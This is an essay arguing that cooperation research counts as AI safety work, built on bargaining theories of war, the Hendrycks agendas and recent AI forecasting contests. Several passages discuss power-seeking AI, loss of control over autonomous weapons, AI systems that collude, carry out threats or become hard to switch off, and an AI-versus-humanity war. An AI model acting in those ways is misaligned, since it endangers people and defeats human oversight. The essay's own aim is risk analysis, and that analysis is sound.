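# Two reasons to treat cooperation as AI safety research: human conflict worsened by AI, and conflict between AI systems

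## Why parties fight when a deal would cost both less

Biologists, economists and political scientists have studied for decades how parties whose interests partly conflict can cooperate to reach outcomes that leave each of them better off. More recently, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, have counted research on cooperation as part of their own work. They give two reasons, which differ in whose conflict the research should prevent.

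According to the human-conflict rationale, cooperation research matters because AI makes wars, crises and races among people more dangerous. A 2021 agenda for machine learning safety makes this argument. According to the AI-conflict rationale, cooperation research matters because advanced AI systems may fail to bargain and may destroy great value by fighting one another or carrying out threats. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out a research agenda based on that worry for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* separates suffering that is a side effect of a vast project, suffering that intelligent beings inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises in nature without anyone's intervention.

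Researchers in the wider field take no side between the two answers. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed the name Cooperative AI for research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare, whoever the parties are. They listed the abilities this requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others believe, and building institutions. They also thought AI research had focused too much on pure conflict, such as chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. By their count, such situations accounted for around 10 to 15 percent of the references to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. Pure conflict leaves nothing to cooperate about, but most real disputes are different. Two states may want the same province,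 for example, while both want to avoid casualties.

### Two small games

A cooperation failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than another outcome they could have reached together. The simplest models of it are two-player games in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Clifton, following Macy and Flache, calls such a game a social dilemma when it meets two conditions. First, mutual cooperation is better for each player than mutual defection (R > P), than being the only one to cooperate (R > S), and than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited (2R > T + S). Second, each player has a reason to defect, because defecting is the better choice against a cooperator (T > R, called greed), against a defector (P > S, called fear),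 or both.

The two games that matter most here have these payoffs in Clifton's version, with the first player's number first:

| What the players do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −10, −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does, so both defect and each ends at −2, though each would get −1 if both cooperated. Political scientists have long used the game as a model of arms races, in which both states arm though both would prefer that neither did. A conditional commitment would help, because if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best reply is to cooperate too. More talk would not help, because neither player is missing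 any information.

Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, where cooperating means swerving. It has two stable outcomes, each with one driver swerving, and each driver prefers the one in which the other gives way. If nothing settles which it will be, the players may randomise. With these payoffs the balance comes when each drives on one time in ten, which means a crash one time in a hundred. Commitment works differently here. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, unless the other has just done the same. (Strictly, these numbers meet the third condition for a social dilemma only as an equality, since 2R and T + S are both zero. Nothing in what follows depends on it.)

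### The room for a deal

Players in these games choose between two moves. States, firms and many AI systems can also talk, make offers and divide what they are disputing, which makes fighting harder to explain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two sides that know they will both lose something by fighting don't agree in advance on roughly what the war would have decided, and keep what it would have destroyed. Most later work has adopted this form of the puzzle.

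Suppose sides A and B both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, B wins it otherwise, and each side loses 10 to the fighting regardless of who wins. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, a total of 80. Because the territory is worth 100, any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

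Fearon proved that a deal both parties prefer to fighting always exists, assuming that neither positively likes gambling and that they can divide the stake finely. Suppose the stake is scaled to 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the parties c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The width of this bargaining range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, whatever the value of p. A weak party therefore gets a worse deal than a strong one, but a deal still exists, so an uneven balance of power does not by itself explain war.

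Now suppose the two sides disagree about who would win. A thinks its chance is 0.8, so it thinks war is worth 70 and will accept no less in a deal. B thinks A's chance is 0.5, so it thinks war is worth 40 and will leave A no more than 60, which means there is no split both would accept.

The general condition follows in one line. Let p<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of A's chance, p<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of the same chance, and V the value of the stake. A demands at least p<sub>A</sub>V − c<sub>A</sub>, and B concedes at most p<sub>B</sub>V + c<sub>B</sub>. The range is empty when

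(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) × V > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>,

that is, when the gap in beliefs times the stake exceeds the sum of the two costs. Here the gap is worth 30 and the costs come to 20. Milder optimism is survivable: with estimates of 0.7 and 0.55 the gap is worth 15, and splits giving A between 60 and 65 still suit both. A larger stake makes the same disagreement more dangerous, provided that the costs do not grow along with it.

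The costs in this condition are those the decision-makers themselves feel. If two leaders expect soldiers and citizens to bear nearly all the suffering, and each leader feels a cost of only 1, the range shrinks to between 59 and 61, and a disagreement of three percentage points is enough to eliminate it. Fearon sets aside such leaders, along with irrational ones, because he wants to know whether war can happen without them. But he thinks leaders who escape the costs of war matter a good deal in practice.

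### What closes it

Fearon's answer to his own puzzle has three parts: private information, inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

Private information could explain the gap in beliefs. Two rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, one must know something the other doesn't. Both would gain by pooling what they know, but each also wants a good deal, and a party that can get more by looking strong will claim to be strong whether it is or not. The other side knows this and discounts the claim. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London that some "blustering in St. Petersburg" was only to be expected. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more believable, but partly because they raise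 the risk of war.

Fearon's best example of conflicting estimates is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. We cannot infer from one war how often conflicts start this way.

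Two sides can agree on each side's chance of winning and still fight if one is unsure how much the other minds fighting. In the territory example, both sides now agree that A's chance is 0.6, and A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A thinks there is a 75% chance that war would cost B 30, in which case B will concede up to 90, and a 25% chance that it would cost B only 10, in which case B will concede up to 70. If A demands 70, B will accept either way. If A demands 90, A has a 75% chance of getting 90 and a 25% chance of a war worth 50 to A, for an average of 80. A rational A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 25% chance of a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

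The second explanation, inability to commit, applies even when neither side is ignorant of anything. Suppose that the territory yields 100 in each of two years, that the winner of a war keeps it for whatever time is left, and that a war again costs each side 10. A is rearming, so its probability of winning will rise from 0.3 this year to 0.9 next year. If B attacks now, B can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 and A can expect 50. Peace would save the two sides 20 in total. But next year A could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so nobody will believe a promise from A to settle for less than that. If B waits, it can get at most all of this year's 100 and 20 of next year's, or 120 in total. B therefore attacks, even though both sides know they would be better off with a peace in which A took 60 over the two years and B took 140.

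In this example, B goes to war to avoid the bargain it would have to accept once A is strong, even though it may not fear that A will attack. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately, from preventive wars to coups. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's guaranteed payoff jumps by more than peace would save. In the example, it jumps by 30, from 50 to 80, and peace saves only 20. Large, sudden shifts of power are therefore much more dangerous than slow ones.

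An advantage to striking first can also rule out a deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B will leave A no more than 55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, and that some other problem then prevents agreement.

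Fearon's third explanation is that some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. If A must have all of the territory or none of it, no split between 50 and 70 is possible. Fearon was lukewarm about this explanation because parties can usually pay each other off, trade one issue against another or take turns. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

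Powell developed that aside into a general objection. War over an indivisible territory is already a lottery, with the losses of fighting added. If A and B instead drew lots with the same odds, 0.6 to 0.4, A's prospects would be worth 60 instead of 50 and B's 40 instead of 30. So even when the stake can't be divided, there is an agreement that both prefer to war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 30 to it, so B fights unless something holds it to the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if it binds the loser. Indivisibility is therefore a commitment problem, which reduces the list of explanations from three to two. Clifton accepts the argument and imagines the lottery as a simulated war, run on a simulator that both sides trust. The AI safety textbook section *Conflict* still gives indivisible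 stakes as a separate reason why AI agents might fight.

Powell's reply seems right to me as a point of logic, but

 it leaves open which of the two remaining problems does more harm. Powell's own evidence points towards commitment, at least for long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted five years or more, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. Ignorance of the enemy is a poor explanation for the fifth year of a war. Britain's path to war in 1939 is awkward for the information account in another way. The more confident British leaders became about what Hitler wanted, the less willing they were to settle with him. If Powell is right about such cases, better forecasting and better intelligence would not have prevented them, and a tool that offers only those things addresses half of the problem.

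Parties can also miss a deal through miscoordination, a cause that Clifton describes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* and that neither Fearon's list nor Powell's shorter one includes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human capabilities or better.) Suppose A binds itself irrevocably to accept no less than 65 of the territory, and at the same moment B binds itself to accept no less than 40. Each demand alone fits a split inside the range of 50 to 70, but together they add up to 105, more than the whole territory. The deal fails even though both sides know the odds and the costs and both can commit. This is the crash in Chicken, and a greater ability to commit can make it more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, also treats miscoordination separately from conflict and from collusion,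 which is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others.

### Who the parties are

The argument so far applies to any two parties, A and B. When AI is involved in the dispute, it matters who holds the beliefs, who makes the promises and who bears the losses from a war, so four cases need separate treatment.

People may use AI tools to fight each other. In the territorial dispute, the two governments' leaders might make the decisions themselves but use AI to estimate the odds, plan campaigns and build weapons. These tools can change every number in the example, including the gap in beliefs. Clifton notes that catastrophic failures of cooperation could happen this way, without any AI system that acts like an agent.

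People may also delegate decisions to AI. A government still sets its aims in a dispute but lets an AI system decide when to return fire or which offer to accept. The other side then has to predict the system as well as the government. Delegating such a decision may help the government commit to a threat, since the threat is more believable when nobody will be there to reconsider it, but the government also loses the chance to change its mind.

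AI systems may also act for rival principals, a principal being the person, firm or state a system represents. The systems themselves then bargain, make threats and may fight. Dafoe and colleagues expect cooperation to shift from dealings between people towards dealings between their machines as AI improves. They call the task of making a system do what its principal wants a "vertical" problem, and the task of getting several principals to a good joint outcome a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem for both systems does not solve the horizontal one, because two perfectly obedient systems can still fight if their principals want the same territory.

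Finally, an AI system may pursue aims that no principal gave it, and may come into conflict with other AI systems or with people. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a war between AI and humanity and argues that both main causes of war would be especially likely in that conflict. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret how it works, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently. The last point fits poorly with Fearon's framework, which assumes that rational parties with the same evidence reach the same estimate.

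The human-conflict rationale is mainly about people who fight with AI tools or delegate decisions to AI, while the AI-conflict rationale is mainly about AI systems that do the bargaining and fighting, whether they act for rival principals or for no principal. The boundary is loose because a government can hand decisions to an AI system one at a time until the system is running the whole dispute.

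## The case from human conflict

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda in four areas for people who work on machine learning (ML), the method behind most current AI. Robustness research helps systems withstand attackers and highly unusual events, monitoring research helps people notice hazards, and alignment research tries to give systems the right goals. The fourth area, systemic safety (called external safety in early versions), uses ML to make the surroundings in which people use AI less dangerous. The paper argues that an AI system is more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong purpose, where those surroundings are "insecure or turbulent".

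"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes two problems related to human conflict. The first is cyberdefence. Attackers who break into ordinary software can take control of the AI systems that run on it, and ML may make it easier to attack power grids and other infrastructure. The second is the quality of decisions in governments and military command centres. The paper points out that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, but misunderstanding and political turbulence made them very unsafe during the Cold War and led to several close calls. It suggests that future crises might be similarly risky as militaries adopt ML. It proposes software that forecasts events and raises questions leaders have overlooked, which could correct misperceptions and so make rash decisions and "inadvertent escalation" less likely.

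After noting that its list is incomplete, the paper says in one sentence that using ML to facilitate cooperation "may emerge as a research area", citing Dafoe and colleagues. It gives no argument for this and suggests no projects.

### The fuller argument of 2022

The argument came a year later, when Hendrycks and a co-author revisited the agenda in terms of existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They did so in the fifth post of a series called Pragmatic AI Safety. They explained that the 2021 paper had avoided discussing existential risk fully because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave a shorter version of the argument in an appendix, much of it in the same words.

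Both texts put the path from AI to war under cyberdefence, not cooperation. Large, reliable, automated cyberattacks could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers. Great powers in conflict have an incentive to "search the darkest corners of technology" for devastating weapons. That raises the likelihood of AI weapons, AI that seeks power, and unprecedented weapons that AI helps to invent. The authors count each as an existential risk.

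They give several reasons for cooperation research. One is that cooperation makes conflict less likely and the world less turbulent, which is the human-conflict rationale. Another concerns how AI systems deal with one another. In the post, they call it highly plausible that many AI systems, aligned in different ways, will coexist. Even if each superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) serves one person perfectly, the systems and their owners can still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies". This argument is close to the AI-conflict rationale, but without its emphasis on threats and suffering.

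The 2022 texts also express the hope that cooperating AI systems could rein in a system that seeks power. The post says this requires the others to be stronger together than the one they restrain. As some reassurance, it notes that the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world, and it suggests tracking advanced chips so that no single system outgrows the rest. It also concedes that in some settings a small advantage can grow very large. The 2022 texts therefore draw on both rationales, and someone who rejects one argument may still accept the research because of another.

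### Races between states and between firms

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for a wider public and named competition as one of four main sources of catastrophe. They think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that people did not act together to stop this competition.

In the military race they describe, AI speeds up combat until people can no longer follow it, which pushes each military to hand more decisions to machines. In the stock market crash of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of value in minutes. If rival states automate retaliation, a false alarm could similarly set off attack and counterattack before anyone could step in, which the authors call a flash war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The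 officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction, but an automated system might have fired.

They also think AI makes leaders more willing to start wars. Autonomous weapons let a state attack without risking its own soldiers, so its leaders face less opposition at home. In the bargaining model, when leaders expect a war to hurt them less, the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting narrows. AI could also help cyberattackers hide their identity, and a victim might then retaliate against an uninvolved country.

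Companies compete for customers, and one that tests its AI carefully releases it later and risks losing to one that doesn't, so even cautious companies feel pressure to hurry. The authors compare this with the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in 25 months to fend off foreign competition, and which had a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. They argue that, over a longer period, competition favours AI systems that spread because they are useful or hard to switch off, whether or not they are good for people.

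### The argument in steps

None of these texts sets out the whole argument as a list of premises. Assembled from all of them, it runs as follows:

1. AI makes attacks, and cyberattacks above all, cheaper, faster and more numerous.
2. These attacks, together with the speed and uncertainty that AI brings to warfare, make political turbulence and great-power conflict more likely.
3. Conflict, and competition short of conflict, push states and firms to build and deploy dangerous AI.
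4. Better cooperation weakens each of these links.

If all four premises are true, research that improves cooperation lowers the risk of a catastrophe from AI. It would then count as AI safety research even if it changed nothing inside any model. The argument is also stronger than one in which each premise depends on the one before it. States and firms can race in peacetime, so premise 3 could be true even if no cyberattack ever led to a war.

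### From cheaper attacks to war

In 2021, when neural networks were only starting to write useful code, Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of automated cyberattacks speculative. Few would now doubt that AI helps attackers, but defenders can use the same tools, and it is less clear whether they will benefit as much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that cyber conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect if defence does not improve as much as offence. Premise 1 therefore depends on the balance between the two, and good research on defence could make it false. The 2022 post lists a related criticism, that funders would have to discourage work on new attack capabilities for the area to do any good.

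There is less evidence that cyberattacks would lead to war. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), states have mostly responded to cyberattacks with restraint or with cyberattacks of their own, apart from some arrests and sanctions. Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, an example the 2023 overview uses, but no great-power war followed.

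AI could change this by increasing the number of cyberattacks. Suppose that one attack in 10,000 does enough damage to provoke a military response. A hundred attacks then carry a 1% chance of provoking at least one, while 10,000 attacks carry a 63% chance. The 1-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the calculation treats attacks as independent, though governments that suffer thousands of attacks may become harder to provoke. AI could also make military escalation less likely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that if AI makes cyberattacks easier, they become a more attractive way to retaliate, so a dispute is more likely to stay in cyberspace.

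AI might also lead to war in other ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is stronger. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy has already broken into its systems. Both problems widen the gap between the two sides' estimates of who would win, which is how private information causes war in Fearon's account. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that hostile acts short of open warfare could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages of escalation. It also warns that a state that has fallen behind in AI might strike its rival's AI infrastructure.

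Such a strike would be a preventive war of the kind Powell explains. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it would happen: leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They think the risk would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. They also note that advanced AI could favour peace, for example by helping states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. Premise 2 is plausible as a claim about the direction of the risk, but nobody has measured its size.

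Even a great-power war might not threaten humanity's survival. One criticism in the 2022 post is that if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to be a large one. On that view, people should protect particular AI models from theft, but better security in general would not help. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worth preventing even if humanity recovered, but that doesn't make preventing it AI safety research. The reply that fits the argument is that war matters here as a step towards dangerous AI, which makes the argument depend heavily on premise 3.

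### From conflict to dangerous AI

Hendrycks and Mazeika expect states to find it hard not to build increasingly powerful AI weapons, because the country with the most intelligent AI could have a strategic advantage. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues gives an example in which giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If autonomy removes the danger of defeat and loss of control means extinction, a leader who weighs outcomes by their probability will choose more autonomy whenever extinction seems less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. A leader who sees the war as a struggle for survival may well judge defeat to be that bad.

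The enemy can reason the same way. If both sides take the gamble and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%, and neither gains the advantage that seemed to justify the danger. As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, both would prefer that neither had gambled, but the payoffs here are much worse.

The calculation assumes that unsafe AI helps to win wars, which may be wrong, because militaries want weapons that behave predictably and follow orders. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examined this assumption for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not direct wars between great powers. They find it plausible that war leads to hasty deployment, but only if safety measures greatly reduce speed or capability and combatants care more about those than about reliability. Of the three dangers they trace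 to such wars, they call loss of control over AI the most speculative, and they decline to break it down into a formal risk model. They are cautious partly because they are unsure whether smaller combatants will get highly capable AI. That doubt does not apply to the United States or China, but it is still uncertain how much safety measures would reduce the speed or capability of their systems.

The post also lists the objection that the argument is "just realpolitik" because it assumes that AI is much safer in the right hands, when it would be about equally safe or unsafe in anyone's. This objection counts against security work that aims only to keep AI away from rivals. It has less force against premise 3, that rivalry makes everyone's systems more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that whichever superpower leads an AI race, haste encourages both to lower their safety standards,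 and both could lose control.

The evidence about firms is mostly by analogy. The overview cites the Ford Pinto, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal that had cut spending on maintenance and training. These cases show that commercial pressure can make companies careless with lives. But the overview also describes the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters as accidents that happened with little competitive pressure, so ending the races would leave some of the danger.

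### What cooperation could change

The 2022 texts offer the least argument for premise 4, although the case for cooperation research depends on it. In discussing what would make AI weapons less likely, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that cyberdefence reduces the incentive to attack and that better forecasting reduces conflict. They claim less for cooperative AI, which they say could "partially help rein in weaponized AIs". Elsewhere they write that cooperation reduces the probability of conflict, but this is close to true by definition, and they would still need to show that research can produce the cooperation.

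The two main causes of bargaining failure call for different remedies. When the cause is private information, forecasting tools could bring the two sides' estimates closer together. They could also calm a race in which, as the 2022 post notes, developers may deploy AI hastily because they wrongly believe others are further ahead. When the cause is a commitment problem, as in the gamble over autonomous weapons, the two sides need an agreement that each can check. The 2023 overview therefore recommends international agreements with strong verification and enforcement.

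Cooperation can also stop a crisis from growing. Kempkey and colleagues model the risk that smaller wars lead to a great-power war as a product of four terms: the rate of smaller wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody defuses. In a made-up example, there are ten smaller wars in a decade, 20% draw in great powers, 10% of those escalate, and diplomacy defuses 80% of the escalations. The expected number of great-power wars is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 per decade. If AI raises the first two percentages to 30% and 20% and lowers the share defused to 60%, the expected number rises sixfold to 0.24. Restoring only the share defused to 80% halves that to 0.12. Moderate changes at several stages multiply, so improving one stage can be worthwhile even if the others stay bad.

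The same authors give a historical reason to care about the last stage. No Cold War proxy war led to direct war between the superpowers, which they attribute to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. It relied on direct communication, hours to decide, loose ties between the superpowers and their proxies, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and make involvement in proxy wars harder to deny.

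Some of the criticisms listed in the post apply to the remedies themselves. Forecasts can create a false sense of security, and the 2021 agenda already warned that leaders might rely on them too heavily or take more risks because of them. Cooperation may help groups collude. It also connects people and systems more closely, which can let failures spread faster and make extreme events worse. The post does not answer this last criticism, but the criticism does not apply to every kind of cooperation. For example, an agreement to limit automated retaliation would loosen the connection between two militaries and give people time to notice a false alarm.

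### Why not leave it to diplomats?

Preventing wars and restraining arms races has traditionally been work for diplomats, and the 2023 overview's recommendations lend some support to leaving it to them. To reduce the risks of racing, the overview proposes safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI, and AI for cyberdefence. Only the last is clearly an ML research programme, and the list does not include research on making AI systems more cooperative.

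The 2021 agenda calls policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and acknowledges the limits of "techno-solutionism". It concentrates on ML research because most of its expected readers were ML researchers, who could apply their skills to these problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika also agree that policy can reduce the danger of AI weapons, but leave it outside their scope. Audience and scope explain the focus on ML, but they don't show that an ML researcher would achieve more by working on cooperation than on alignment or robustness.

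A better reply is that diplomats can only agree on what somebody knows how to do. A treaty limiting military AI, for example, needs a way to check compliance, which is partly a technical problem. The 2021 agenda also mentions tools for auditing AI companies, and argues that regulators can set stricter standards once researchers have produced ready-made safety methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that leaders' choices in a crisis depend on which ideas and tools already exist, so researchers have to prepare them beforehand. They also argue that a safety project need not directly prevent a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes.

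These replies justify work on tools that negotiators lack, but they are weaker where the obstacle is a lack of political will. Governments can already promise, without new software, that a human will make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, as the 2023 overview recommends. But their rivals would still need some way to check the promise before relying on it.

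## Research that the human-conflict case puts first

Leaders and negotiators could use several things that researchers might build: better forecasts in a crisis, help with mediation, ways to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, and AI agents that are inclined to cooperate. Forecasting and cooperative agents both appear in the 2022 post in which Hendrycks and a co-author rated areas of safety research. They gave each area one to three dots for importance (how much success would reduce existential risk), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how readily more work would bring progress). The three areas of systemic safety scored as follows:

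| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

"Improving epistemics" is their name for tools that help political leaders forecast events and think through decisions. They gave it two dots for importance because it would not solve any fundamental problem in AI safety by itself. They also gave it two for tractability because, although it only applies existing machine learning, they considered the task "fairly outside the capabilities of current models". They gave cooperative AI three dots for importance because they thought it was the area of systemic safety aimed most directly at existential risk. They gave it only one for tractability because research on several AI agents making long series of decisions was especially difficult at the time.

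### Forecasting

A forecasting system takes a question with a definite answer, such as whether the United States will attack Iran by a certain date, and returns a probability. The company Cassi AI builds a system that splits the question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, filters it, and gets forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

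In the argument from human conflict, such systems should narrow the gap between rivals' estimates of who would win a war. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and no split satisfies both. If A uses a forecasting system and concludes that the true figure is 0.6, it will accept as little as 50. B will still concede up to 60, so a deal is possible even though B's estimate hasn't changed.

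On ordinary questions, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system came third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In the summer cup, an AI system won for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026), and AFP reported in October that another had come second. A year earlier, the forecaster de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but de Neufville now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

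A single cup is a small sample, but other contests had similar results. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

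The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on an ongoing test of AI forecasters. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction.) Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams do better. That criticism does not apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and bots compete at the same time.

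Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems partly copy the betting odds on prediction markets. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices that testers had shown it. An AI system that the *Financial Times* tested on US interest rate decisions only matched the market, and relied heavily on market data. In a sudden crisis over secret troop movements, there may be no well-informed market to copy.

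A leader in a crisis also needs answers to conditional questions, such as whether the other side will back down if the leader mobilises. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

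Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose that half of all crises are serious, and that leaders mobilise in 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the mild ones. War follows 40% of serious crises and 5% of mild ones, whether or not leaders mobilise. War therefore follows 33% of decisions to mobilise and 12% of decisions not to, even though mobilising has no effect. A leader deciding whether to mobilise needs a causal forecast, which separates the effect of mobilising from the signs of danger that prompted it.

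AI systems might manage this by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many forecasts to ask of people but easy for a machine to produce. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander acknowledges that the game can provide only preliminary evidence, because the real world is harder to forecast.

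Other tools would raise questions that a leader has overlooked and, according to the 2022 post, could also point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. A tool might have raised the question of why anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Language models can easily produce such questions, but the quality of the questions is hard to measure because, unlike forecasts, they can't be checked against what happens by a certain date.

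Forecasts have been least accurate about AI progress itself, so they may do little to calm races between developers. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open math problems, by the end of the year.

The 2022 ratings for forecasting now look dated. The 2022 paper says that few people cared about the subject, but several start-ups now sell AI forecasts, and 274 bots entered the contest that Wilson describes. A tractability rating of two dots seems too low for ordinary forecasting questions, but still about right for the conditional and causal questions that come up in a crisis.

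### Could better advice embolden leaders?

More accurate forecasts do not always make war less likely. In the earlier case, A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B will concede up to 90 if war would be very damaging to it and up to 70 if not, and war is worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B would concede 90, demanding 90 is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 to A on average. B would accept a demand for 70 either way, so A demands 70 and there is no war.

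Now A gets a better forecasting system. Half the time it raises A's estimate to 60%, and half the time it lowers the estimate to 20%. At 60%, demanding 90 is worth 74, so A makes that demand and accepts a 40% chance of war. Averaged over both cases, the risk of war has risen from zero to 20%, although the forecasts are accurate and A is better off on average. A perfect system would bring the risk back to zero, because A would know exactly what B would concede. Warning A about the danger would not help, because A has already taken it into account.

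Information that only one side has can also rule out a deal. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, so both would accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70. A's system then discovers a weakness in B's defences, and A correctly raises its estimate to 0.85. A now demands at least 75, but B will concede only 70. A cannot prove its case without revealing the weakness, which B would then repair. Japan faced the same problem before its war with Russia in 1904.

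Leaders may also trust a system that is bad at predicting rare disasters. The 2022 post notes that testing this ability would require decades of historical data. Suppose a system gives a 0.1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time. If fifty such events are independent, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case the system will look excellent.

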